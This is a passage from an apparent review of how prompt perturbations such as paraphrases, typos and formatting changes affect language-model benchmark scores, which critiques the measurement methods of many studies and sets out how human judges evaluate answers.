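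Two smaller tests used written output. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes cut Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied altered spellings, such as "numbe r" for "number", into their programs, so the code would not run. HumanEval prompts contain the names the program must use, so splitting those names arguably changes the task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, padding cut Qwen's score from 65.1% to 20.5% but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's only from 53.8% to 49.2%.

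### Paraphrased questions with written answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH-500. They gave the questions to 13 models, which wrote their answers freely. For the mathematical questions, they treated equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. For the factual questions, four model graders labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a label counted only if at least three of them agreed.

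Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases received conflicting labels. On SimpleQA, for example, GPT-4.1's gains and losses cancelled out. Its accuracy was 38.3% on the original questions and 38.4% when Faghih and colleagues took the most common label across each question's wordings. Under the most common label, about 45 of the 1,040 questions changed from correct to not correct, and about 46 changed the other way.

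The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy (%) on the original wording, its average accuracy across wordings, and the percentage of questions it answered correctly in every wording.

| Benchmark | Original wording | Average over wordings | Right under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 25.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 70.0 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 84.6 |

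The published conflict rates are not fully consistent with these figures. Faghih and colleagues report a conflict rate of 15% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K. But if the model answered 94% of the original questions correctly and only 70% correctly under every wording, its answers must have conflicted on at least 24%. The highest rate they report, 47%, may therefore be too low.

On the factual questions, however, a conflict doesn't always involve a correct answer. It also counts as a conflict if a model answers one wording wrongly and declines to answer another. Qwen-3 1.7B had conflicting labels on 47% of the SimpleQA questions but answered only about 1% of the originals correctly, so most of its conflicts must have been between wrong answers and no answer. High consistency can also be misleading. Hua and colleagues' figure of 88% for SimpleQA came from GPT-4.1-mini, which answered only 15.7% of the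 original questions correctly in Faghih and colleagues' test, so the model was probably consistent on many questions because it failed to answer any wording correctly.

The share of questions a model answers correctly under every wording also depends on how many wordings there are. A model with an independent 3% chance of failing on each wording would be right under all of them on 89% of questions with four wordings and 76% with nine. Faghih and colleagues used an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question on GSM8K, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from a test with only two or three.

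Faghih and colleagues take a correct answer under at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge but can't retrieve it reliably. They argue that a lucky guess is unlikely when the model has no options to choose from, but more wordings also give it more chances to succeed. To draw on that knowledge, they had models paraphrase a question before answering it. This raised GPT-3.5's share of correct answers on SimpleQA from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of incorrect answers also rose, from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer less often. At least part of the gain may therefore have come from answering more questions.

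Larger Qwen 3 models were generally more consistent, and so were models that reasoned at length. Qwen 3 8B answered 75.5% of MATH-500 questions correctly under every wording without reasoning, and 94.2% with it. On GSM8K, the share rose from 62.3% to 72.8%.

### Whether the ranking of models survives

The studies also seem to disagree about whether prompt changes affect model rankings. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks with five paraphrases of each question. Most scores fell, but the order of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark. In *Brittlebench*, however, a single change to the prompt altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases.

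One reason for the difference is that the models in Lunardi and colleagues' study were far apart, with average accuracy ranging from 24% to 87%, so losing a few points would rarely change a model's rank by much. The figure from *Brittlebench* counts any change in rank order, including a swap between two nearly equal models. It also excludes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so it doesn't show how stable comparisons between commercial models are.

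How much a ranking changes also depends on the type of change made to the prompt. In *Brittlebench*, the average Spearman correlation with the original ranking was between 0.84 and 0.89 for paraphrases, but only 0.63 for line breaks and 0.67 for quotation marks around the prompt. A ranking that changes little under paraphrasing may therefore still depend on the prompt's formatting.

Lunardi and colleagues found that model rankings were stable but answers to individual questions often varied. On average, models gave more than one answer to between 15% and 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Each answer was the option number the model gave the highest probability, not a written reply.

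Consistent models were not always accurate. Four of the weakest models had identical accuracies on all six benchmarks, averaging 24%, which suggests they chose the same option number every time. Accuracy and consistency were negatively correlated among models with up to 15 billion parameters (−0.51) and positively correlated among larger models (0.79).

### Checking that a paraphrase asks the same question

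All these results depend on whether the altered question still has the same answer. For *Brittlebench*, GPT-5, as judge, checked 2,400 questions with the four riskiest word-level changes and found only five failures, a preservation rate of 99.8%. In one kind of failure, splitting the words "greater than" changed the logic of the question.

That rate may be too optimistic. Three experts checked a smaller sample, and their judgments agreed with GPT-5's on 94% of it. Since GPT-5 accepted nearly everything, most of the disagreements were probably over questions that the experts rejected.

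Faghih and colleagues used a longer procedure:

1. GPT-4.1-mini writes paraphrases, following a cue such as reordering the clauses or using a formal tone.
2. A program discards paraphrases that share 80% or more of their words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini checks whether the two questions ask for the same thing.
4. Another model checks whether each question implies the other.

People checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the procedure on 92.4% (GSM8K) to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. Even a small share of faulty paraphrases can have a large effect when a model must be right under every wording. If 7.6% of the GSM8K paraphrases were faulty and spread at random, about half of the questions would have at least one. The real effect is probably smaller, because faults may cluster on certain questions and don't always change the answer.

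Results with a stricter filter suggest that faulty paraphrases do matter for strong models. Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test using only paraphrases that GPT-5 had also approved. They measured how often a model's most common result across wordings differed from its result on the original. The rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 13% for the weaker GPT-3.5. The stricter filter also left fewer paraphrases per question, which may explain part of the fall.

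Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked their paraphrases by hand. Part of their evidence that the paraphrases are sound is that models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases increased. But this would happen with faulty paraphrases too, because adding an answer to a set cannot reduce the number of distinct answers in it.

### Memorised wording

Even a faithful paraphrase can lower a model's score if the model learned the original question and its answer during training. Memorization would then have inflated the original score, and its loss would explain part of the drop. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested this idea on two models with 7 billion parameters, using about 300 questions from each of ARC's Easy and Challenge sets. A model from a different family reworded each question but left the options unchanged.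 The two tested models lost 6 to 10 points.

Memorisation is only one possible cause of these losses. Navarro Carranza did not check whether the questions had appeared in the models' training data. The automatic checks tested whether a paraphrase was long enough and differed from the original, but not whether it meant the same thing. A manual inspection found that some paraphrases added or omitted information.

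Lunardi and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of memorisation by comparing older and newer benchmarks. Older questions have had more time to enter training data, so memorisation should produce more losses on older benchmarks. They found a weak trend in that direction, but with only six benchmarks it was not statistically significant.

Memorisation also can't explain why a model fails on the original wording and then succeeds on a paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues observed many such cases and concluded that memorisation is not the only cause of instability. Memorisation could still explain why losses outnumber gains. On GSM8K, all 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on average across the wordings than on the original. On SimpleQA, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.1. But people disagreed with the paraphrase checks most often on GSM8K, and faulty paraphrases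 would lower scores in the same way.

Newly written questions could help separate the two explanations. A tester would paraphrase them by the same procedure and give both versions to models trained before the questions existed. If scores still fell by about 5 points on the paraphrases, memorised wording could not be the reason. If the drop disappeared, and the new questions were similar to the old ones in difficulty and style, memorisation would become a more likely explanation for the drop on the old benchmark.

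## Perturbation tests on questions with no single right answer

When a question has a known answer, a tester can count how many answers a perturbation turns from right to wrong. A request such as "plan a week in Japan" has no single right answer, because many different plans would be good. Researchers have scored answers to such requests with reward models, used model graders to compare answers before and after a perturbation, used programs to check the countable parts of a reply, and measured how much a model's answers agree. Most of these measures are hard to interpret unless the tester also knows how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

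### TREvaL and the argument against labels

In their 2023 TREvaL study, Wang and colleagues argue for using open questions because a model required to output a single word or letter shows little of its ability to write. They add that a perturbation can do damage without changing the label the model chooses.

They took 1,000 prompts from Natural Questions and discarded the stored answers. Because many questions in that collection have one right answer, they picked prompts to which Beaver-7B, one of the tested models, gave long answers, assuming that a long answer indicates an open question. They then altered each prompt in three ways, by inserting, deleting or substituting letters to create misspellings, by swapping nearby words, and by replacing words with synonyms. They applied each change to 10%, 20% and 33% of the sentence, which gave nine altered versions of every prompt.

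A reward model from the same project as Beaver scored the answers for helpfulness. Wang and colleagues measured robustness by the drop in average reward as a share of the original reward. The table gives the rewards for the strongest version of each change and the average drop over all nine.

| Model | Original prompts | Misspelling | Swapping | Synonyms | Average drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
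| Llama 7B | 22.6 | 15.7 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 7.81 |
| Alpaca 7B | 37.2 | 27.7 | 33.7 | 35.2 | 7.80 |
| Beaver 7B | 43.2 | 28.4 | 38.4 | 40.3 | 10.98 |

Of the three models, Llama has had no training to follow instructions, Alpaca is Llama fine-tuned on examples of instructions with answers, and Beaver is Alpaca trained further on human preferences. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models more helpful but less robust. In the Llama 2 family, the average drop was also larger after fine-tuning, at 4.89% for the original 7B model and 5.41% for its chat version. Model size had no clear effect, since the average drop was 6.26% for the 13B chat model and 5.02% for the 70B chat model.

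A second model scored the same answers for harmfulness, and fine-tuning sometimes seemed to make these scores more stable. The average change was 6.20% for Llama 2 7B and 0.34% for its chat version.

### Does fine-tuning lower robustness?

The average drops of Llama and Alpaca are nearly the same, so in this family only Beaver supports the claim. The claim also relies on percentage drops in a reward score, which depend on the score's arbitrary zero point. Under the heaviest misspelling, Llama's reward fell by 30.5% and Alpaca's by 25.5%, which makes Alpaca look more robust. Adding 20 to every score would change these drops to 16.2% and 16.6%, and Llama would look slightly more robust.

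Measuring the drop in points avoids this problem and makes the claim look stronger. Averaged over the nine changes, Llama lost 1.8 points, Alpaca 2.9 and Beaver 4.7. But Llama's answers were poor to begin with, so its score had less room to fall. If 15 were subtracted from every score, the average losses would become drops of 23% for Llama, 13% for Alpaca and 17% for Beaver, and Llama would rank as the least robust of the three.

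Even the losses in points are doubtful, because the reward model also reads the prompt. The pairs of answers used to train it usually share a prompt. If r(x, a) is the score of answer a to prompt x, developers fit the scores so that

probability that people prefer a to b = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, b) − r(x, a))).

The reward model's predicted preference between two answers to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged, so the training data do not determine how scores for different prompts compare. TREvaL compares r(x, a) with r(x′, a′), where a is the answer to the original prompt x and a′ is the answer to the altered prompt x′. If the reward model tends to give lower scores to any answer that follows a misspelled prompt, the measured drop will include that effect.

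In one published example of this difficulty, Beaver was asked "what is the meaning of veronica in english?" It replied that Veronica is a female given name of Latin origin meaning "true image", and also a surname, and the reward was 42.3. When "that" replaced "of" in the question, Beaver repeated these points but left out its earlier, doubtful remark that Veronica is short for "Veronica Angela", and the reward fell by a quarter to 31.9. The lower score may be due to the shorter answer, the odd prompt or both. Scoring both answers against the original prompt would rule out the odd prompt as a cause. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a way to test reward models themselves for such sensitivity, using changes as small as extra spaces around punctuation or a meaningless username after the instruction.

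The choice of prompts probably puts Beaver in particular at a disadvantage. Some of Beaver's long answers will have been long by chance, and a new answer to the same prompt would on average be shorter. The reward model seems to give detailed answers higher scores. One prompt asked for five security tools against computer crime. The reward model gave 91.7 to a list that explained each item fully and 40.8 to a brief list of five sensible measures, which Beaver wrote after two words in the prompt were swapped. Beaver's reward might therefore have fallen after any change to the prompt, harmful or not.

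Comparisons between the model families have a different flaw, because Wang and colleagues gave the Llama 2 models bare questions but wrapped the Beaver family's questions in a conversation format. When they tested one question both ways, the chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 73 without the wrapper and 52.3 with it. This difference in format may partly explain the smaller drops in the Llama 2 family.

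Some changes also altered the meaning of the prompt. The mildest misspelling turned "veronica" into "vejonica", and Beaver described a Serbian village of that name. Another prompt asks which Islamic scholar and mathematician died in 1131. It has one right answer, Omar Khayyam. One altered version gives the year as 115. When "historian" replaced "scholar" in the same prompt, Beaver credited the man with the *Tabaqat-i-Akbari*, a sixteenth-century chronicle, but the reward fell by only 6%.

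Wang and colleagues ran another test in which they altered the models' parameters instead of the prompts, and they took the result as further support for their claim. But they describe performance as flattest around Beaver's parameters, which would normally mean that Beaver was the least affected.

Heavy misspelling clearly harms some answers. Asked one garbled version of the question about security tools, Beaver replied, "Nine hoops are used in a game of croquet." The study supports the conclusion that severe misspelling makes these models' answers worse, but it does not support ranking the stages of training.

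### Ties between two written answers

A model grader can directly compare the answers to the original and perturbed questions. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) presents TrustGen, a broad benchmark that includes a robustness test. The test uses 400 labeled questions from datasets such as GLUE and 400 open-ended questions from datasets such as the CNN/DailyMail news articles. Its 14 kinds of perturbation include spelling mistakes, emojis, hashtags, words translated into Chinese, irrelevant text and rare vocabulary.

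For labelled questions, the robustness score is the share of cases in which the model gives the same answer before and after the change. For open questions, it is the share in which a model grader rates the two answers as a tie.

| Model | Same label (%) | Tie between written answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | 98.40 | 71.35 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 97.76 | 58.27 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.63 | 66.15 |
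| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.71 | 51.54 |

Across all models, scores ranged from 88.78% to 99.36% on labelled questions and from 51.54% to 71.35% on open ones. These percentages fit totals of 312 labelled and 520 open questions. They cannot come from the planned 400 of each, so the final sets probably differed from the plan.

TrustGen compares scores that measure different things when it concludes that models are more robust on labelled questions than on open-ended ones. On a labelled question, the labels a model gives before and after the perturbation match even if both are wrong, and a match is likely when there are only two or three labels to choose from. Two written answers almost always differ somewhere, and the grader may prefer one for a reason unrelated to the perturbation. An answer that improves after the perturbation also counts against the model.

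Random sampling adds to the problem. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each token, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable one. TrustGen set it to 0 and left nine of the 19 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, out of the open column because they could not be run that way. TrustGen explains that a model with a higher temperature may answer the same question differently each time, which would make it look less robust than it is.

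Even at temperature 0, a single extra space in the prompt can lead the model to begin with a different word and then write a different, equally good answer. The tie rate needs to be compared with the rate when a model answers the same prompt twice at an ordinary temperature. A tie rate of 66% would be close to what chance variation produces if the grader called 70% of those same-prompt pairs ties, but it would suggest a substantial effect if the grader called 95% of them ties.

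The untied pairs provide better evidence. Chance variation should make the second answer better about as often as worse, provided the grader doesn't favor either position. TrustGen found that perturbations sometimes improved answers, but that the answers to the original questions won more often overall. This suggests a real loss of quality, although a tie rate alone can't show how large it was.

### Instructions that a program can check

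Some open-ended requests contain a requirement that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, consists of such requests. LANTERN, by Kodavali and Singh, uses IFEval and four multiple-choice exams to test 12 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

On multiple-choice questions, the loss of accuracy depended on the kind of typing error. The table shows the loss on MMLU in points, averaged over the 12 models.

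| Change to the question | 10% of words | 50% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong characters | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Missing letter | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Doubled letter | 0.8 | 2.7 |

The full results show that the "10.6% drop" mentioned earlier is in percentage points, as Phi-3.5-mini fell from 68.65% to 58.05%. They also cast doubt on the two small Gemma models' apparent improvement on MMLU-Pro when the questions contained typing errors. Gemma-2-2B scored 22.17% with mild errors but 7.35% on the clean questions, below the roughly 10% expected from guessing. A fault in the clean run, perhaps in extracting the answers, is a more likely explanation than the robustness that Kodavali and Singh infer.

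Performance on IFEval fell by 2.85% on average. Models trained to follow instructions lost less than base models, and the Llama family lost about 4%. Kodavali and Singh changed the requirements themselves, so these figures do not measure tolerance for harmless changes. The researchers replaced a request for "exactly two different responses" with a request for four, and a ban on commas in an itinerary for Japan with a ban on semicolons. The new requirement may be easier or harder than the old one, and most writers would find it easier to avoid semicolons than commas. One altered prompt requires all lowercase letters and then forbids them, so no reply could satisfy it.

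Checkable instructions could still be used in a robustness test if the tester kept the requirement unchanged and altered the rest of the prompt. In the itinerary example, the tester could misspell "planning a trip" but keep the ban on commas. The same program could then check the replies to the original and altered prompts, without a grader whose judgement might shift with the prompt.

Such a program still checks only form. A model asked for two names for God could reply "bread" and "butter" in the right format and pass. If typing errors made models write worse itineraries that still contained no commas, the score would not change.

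### Agreement among a model's own answers

A tester can also avoid judging quality and ask whether a model gives equivalent answers to equivalent questions. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, extended an earlier measure that had required the answers to be identical. If a model gives answers y₁ to yₙ to n wordings of a question, its consistency is

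consistency = (1 / (n(n − 1))) × the sum of f(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j,

where f is 1 if two answers mean the same and 0 if they don't, or a value in between. Suppose three of four answers agree and the fourth differs. There are 12 ordered pairs, and six of them agree, so the consistency is 0.5.

The result depends on how a program decides that two answers mean the same thing. Raj and colleagues tested several methods on 3,962 paraphrases of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. Three volunteers also judged 903 pairs of answers to 100 of the questions, and agreed well (kappa 0.84). The best method used a model trained to recognise entailment, meaning that one statement follows from another. Its scores correlated at 0.70 with the volunteers' judgements. A paraphrase detector reached 0.52, a count of shared words 0.32 and a count of shared names 0.15. BERTScore, which compares texts using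 a language model's internal representations of their words, reached 0.54, but it gave every model a score between 85 and 93 out of 100 and so hardly distinguished them.

Consistency was unrelated to accuracy. The correlation between the volunteers' judgements of consistency and an automatic measure of accuracy was −0.10. From the smallest to the largest of four OPT models, consistency as measured by the paraphrase detector rose from 27.7 to 37.6, while accuracy fell from 40.0 to 35.2.

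A model can have a consistency of 1 and always be wrong, like the model that always answers "1998" to the question about Michael Jordan's return. On open-ended requests, a model can also have low consistency when all its answers are good. A model asked four times to plan a week in Japan might propose Kyoto, Hokkaido, Okinawa and Hiroshima, and its consistency would be 0 even if all four plans were excellent.

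Measuring similarity over a whole answer can also miss an important error. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a summary may stay close to the original overall while a medical condition, a number or the conclusion changes. They therefore divide each output into segments and look for those whose meaning has changed most.

A newer study of current models shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) altered the politeness, spacing, punctuation, length and sentence form of 96 prompts. They used BERTScore and BLEU, a measure of shared phrases, to compare each answer with the model's answer to the original prompt. In the table, 0 means no change.

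| Model | Change by BLEU | Change by BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.312 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.414 | 0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.120 |

Gemini was the most stable of the three models by BLEU, and GPT-5.4 was the most stable by BERTScore. GPT-5.4 used quite different words after a change in the prompt but apparently said much the same thing. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that BLEU may count harmless paraphrasing as instability. They treat a change above 0.05 as meaningful, but this threshold is a convention and isn't based on how much each model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Some of the variation also came from prompts that were deliberately made longer or shorter, since a model may reasonably match its reply to them.

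A model that gave everyone the same general advice would do perfectly on a test that only paraphrased the questions. A test can catch this by also including changes that ought to alter the answer. In *SCORE*, Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of change to questions about protecting infrastructure from natural hazards. The answers to paraphrased questions had an average similarity of 0.86 to 0.89 with the original answers. They also changed the hazard or the place, for instance from a hurricane in Miami to a wildfire in San Diego, and expected the similarity to fall.

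### Sampling the same prompt twice

The missing comparison in most of these designs is simple to make. The tester gives the model the unchanged prompt twice, at the temperature that people will use, and measures the difference between the two answers in the same way as the difference after a perturbation. The effect of the perturbation is then

excess change = average difference between answers to the original and altered prompts − average difference between two answers to the original prompt.

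In *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) measured how consistent answers were across four paraphrases of a question, and across several temperatures for a single wording.

| Model | Paraphrases (%) | Same wording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 53.9 | 82.1 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 43.6 | 62.1 |
| StableVicuna 13B | 38.5 | 55.9 |
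| Llama 2 13B | 20.7 | 23.6 |

Llama 2's answers were nearly as inconsistent when the wording stayed the same (second column) as when it was paraphrased (first column), so the first column alone exaggerates the model's sensitivity to paraphrasing. For text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model, rewording lowered consistency by 28 points. The comparison is imperfect because raising the temperature adds more randomness than asking twice at one setting.

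How much the baseline matters depends on the measure. A measure that counts any difference, such as a tie rate or a consistency score, registers a change even if the perturbation did nothing. An average quality score has no such bias, because chance raises some scores and lowers others. Suppose the scores of repeated answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between two single answers then has a standard deviation of about 14, so a fall of 10 points on one prompt means little. The average difference over 1,000 prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a fall of 2 points would be hard to explain by chance. TREvaL's averages are therefore fairly safe from sampling noise, except for noise from the choice of prompts, but its individual examples are not.

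In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used repeated sampling to re-examine claims that medical advice from models changes with a patient's gender or writing style. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic, rather than open ones. For each of 100 cases, the researchers drew ten answers to the original text and ten to each altered version. Of the 24 comparisons (four kinds of change, three questions and two Llama models), 14 showed more change than sampling noise could explain.

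They also compared each change with an ordinary paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text, where possible. Twelve of the 14 effects then disappeared, although the two comparisons also used different statistical tests. Repeated sampling shows whether a change to the prompt had any effect, and the paraphrase comparison helps determine if that effect was specific to the change. Repeated sampling is the more basic check for a general robustness test, because the tester wants to measure sensitivity to harmless rewording.

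The baseline also differs between models. In one of these comparisons, the 8B and 70B models changed their answers by almost the same amount, but the 70B model's repeated answers varied less than half as much. The change was statistically significant only for the 70B model.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) applies repeated sampling to five survey questions without right answers, such as the most important problem or a person's main source of news. Four models answered 200 times under each of three conditions: a fixed prompt, versions with different spacing or punctuation, and ten paraphrases. Changes in spacing and punctuation raised the average entropy of the answers by only 0.01 nats over the fixed prompt, but paraphrases raised it by 0.98, equivalent to about 2.7 times as many equally likely answers. Answers to the fixed prompt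 already varied a great deal. For Llama 3.1 8B, their entropy was between 3.35 and 4.81 nats, depending on the question. Entropy does not measure whether paraphrasing made the answers worse, and for a simulated survey more variety may be an improvement.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) divides the variance in creative answers among its sources. For originality, the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance, the choice of model for 41% and repeated sampling for 11%. For fluency, which in creativity research means the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4%, the model for 51% and repeated sampling for 34%. A tester who collects only one answer per prompt could easily mistake sampling variation for an effect of the wording. The prompts used different strategies, such as assigning the model a persona, and were meant to affect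 the result, so the 36% does not measure poor robustness.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates variation over ten repeated runs from variation over 30 versions of a prompt. If a model refuses to answer nearly every time, the paper leaves the measure of random variation undefined instead of setting it to zero, because a zero would make constant refusal look like perfect stability.

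Of these designs, *AlienBench* (2026) comes closest to testing robustness in open writing. It measures novelty by asking models to imagine a creature on an alien planet. It also includes five rewordings of the prompt, with ten answers per model to each. The rank correlation of the models' average novelty scores between the original prompt and the rewordings ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. Some of the rewordings may have suggested different creatures, since one says that the creature "evolved" on the planet. Averaging ten answers also reduces noise but doesn't remove it. Comparing two separate batches of answers to the original prompt would show how far below 1 the correlation falls by chance, and so how much of the drop to 0.66 is due to the wording.

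## What human judges agree on, and what their judgement costs

Reward models, consistency scores and programs that check for commas all replace a human reader. Testers can also ask people to judge the answers, but even experts often disagree about which of two long answers is better, and a careful comparison can take half an hour.

### Ways of asking for a judgement

Suppose a model writes two plans for a week in Japan. Plan A covers all seven days but sends the traveller to a museum on a day it is closed. Plan B contains no mistakes but stops after the sixth day. The table shows what a judge might record under each common protocol.

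| Protocol | What the judge decides | Possible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | Is each plan acceptable? | A yes, B yes |
| Rating scale | How good is each plan, from 1 to 5? | A 4, B 3 |
| Pairwise preference | Which plan is better? | A |
| Ranking | What is the order of three or more plans? | A, C, B |
| Marking by criterion | Is each plan accurate? Is it complete? | A no and yes, B yes and no |
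| Public voting | Which answer to the voter's own prompt is better? | A, B, a tie, or both bad |

Marking answers as correct or incorrect suits short answers, and the human judges for Kamalloo and colleagues and for Hua and colleagues did this. On an open question, each judge has to decide how good an acceptable answer must be. Rating scales record smaller differences, but one judge's 4 may be another's 3. Asking judges to compare answers with each other avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether the preferred answer is good.

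The best protocol also depends on what the judge has to look for. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had five annotators compare each model-written reply with a human-written one, without telling them which was which. The annotators rated similarity of content on five levels and similarity of style on three, and judged whether the reply was reasonable with a yes or no. In pilot tests, they had struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so asking for a preference mostly added noise.

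### What experts notice

Many studies hire crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for small payments. For *Style Over Substance* (2023), 377 crowdworkers compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The researchers made them wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, to make sure they read the answers.

Experts take much longer. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields to compare pairs of long answers to questions from Reddit. Some pairs had one answer written by a person and one by GPT-3, and the rest had two written by people. The experts took 15 to 30 minutes per question to choose the better answer and explain their choice in a paragraph. The study collected 260 judgements on 140 pairs.

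Kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history, the four fields with more than one expert. Each field had only 20 questions, so their order may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues see the disagreements as differences in how experts weight qualities such as completeness and clarity, rather than as mistakes. They therefore expect any single verdict on overall quality to be partly subjective.

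They also compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from crowdworkers who had judged answers by WebGPT, an OpenAI system that consulted web pages. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and crowdworkers in 20. Experts chose an answer because of completeness in 12 explanations and crowdworkers in 6. Crowdworkers more often chose an answer because it was concise or gave specific details. Both groups most often based their choice on how easy the answer was to follow. The two groups judged different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

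In one pair of answers, an expert rejected the one that wrongly implied that blood thinners break up clots. In another pair, about baldness, an expert preferred the answer that covered both hormonal and environmental causes. If a typo in the question made a model leave out one of those causes, a crowdworker might well prefer the shorter answer, and the test would not detect the drop in quality.

### Ranking systems and diagnosing answers

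*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studied longer texts, the reports that AI research tools write from scientific papers. Five experts read three reports at a time on a computer science question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 questions, which gave 600 pairs of reports to compare.

The two experts gave the same verdict (first better, second better or a tie) on 55.0% of the pairs. If the three verdicts were equally common, the experts would agree on 33% by chance. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if pairs that only one expert called a tie get half credit. That figure can't be right, because half credit for every disagreement would bring the total to only 77.5%. Full credit for those pairs would explain it, and would mean that the experts preferred opposite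 reports in about 17% of the pairs.

Hwang and colleagues then compared the experts' preferences with scores from an automatic benchmark. Kendall's tau was 0.40 for the average results of the six systems but only 0.25 for individual reports. Where both experts agreed, the figures were 0.60 and 0.36. The system-level figures are uncertain because six systems form only 15 pairs. Leaving out one system, Elicit, raised tau from 0.40 to 0.70.

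Preferences are suited to ranking systems partly because many verdicts can be averaged. If experts prefer the better of two systems 60% of the time on any single question, one verdict is little better than a coin toss, but a majority of 100 independent verdicts would favour the better system about 97% of the time. Averaging does not remove a bias that the experts share, such as a liking for long reports.

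A preference also doesn't identify what was wrong with the losing report. In a further test on 20 questions, experts ranked the reports and also marked each one for relevance, coverage and citations. The benchmark's coverage score agreed with their overall preferences on only 25.0% of pairs, but with their coverage marks on 58.3%. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended heavily on citations. A tester who wants to know whether typing errors make a model omit facts should therefore ask experts to mark coverage directly. The additional marks raised the average time for three reports from 45–50 minutes to 90.

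### Confident wording and length

When people give a text a single overall score, they may penalise a serious fault less than an obvious one. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*) had one group of crowdworkers rate 900 texts, such as summaries and product descriptions, from 1 to 5. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and departures from the source text lowered it much less. Annotators also agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected measure) than about refusals (0.94).

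*Human vs. artificial intelligence* reports a similar contrast among three evaluators who compared answers by physicians and ChatGPT to questions about drug treatment. Each preferred the physician's answer in at least 97% of cases. They agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better (0.943 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure), but much less on which answers contained factual errors (0.486). The expert evaluator found such errors in 55.7% of ChatGPT's answers, and the evaluator with intermediate experience found them in 32.9%.

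Hosking and colleagues then told models to sound either confident or cautious. They checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when an answer sounded confident. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

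This bias could reverse the result of a robustness test. If misspelled questions made a model's answers more hesitant but slightly more accurate, crowdworkers might rate them as less accurate.

The effect of length is less consistent. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched Xu and colleagues' experts on 68% of pairs, almost as often as the best automatic scorer they tested (69%). On two sets of WebGPT comparisons, the same rule matched people's choices only 52% and 57% of the time. Longer answers may be more complete, so preferring them isn't necessarily a bias. Reporting the average length of answers before and after a perturbation would at least show whether length could explain a change in preferences.

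### Public voting on Chatbot Arena

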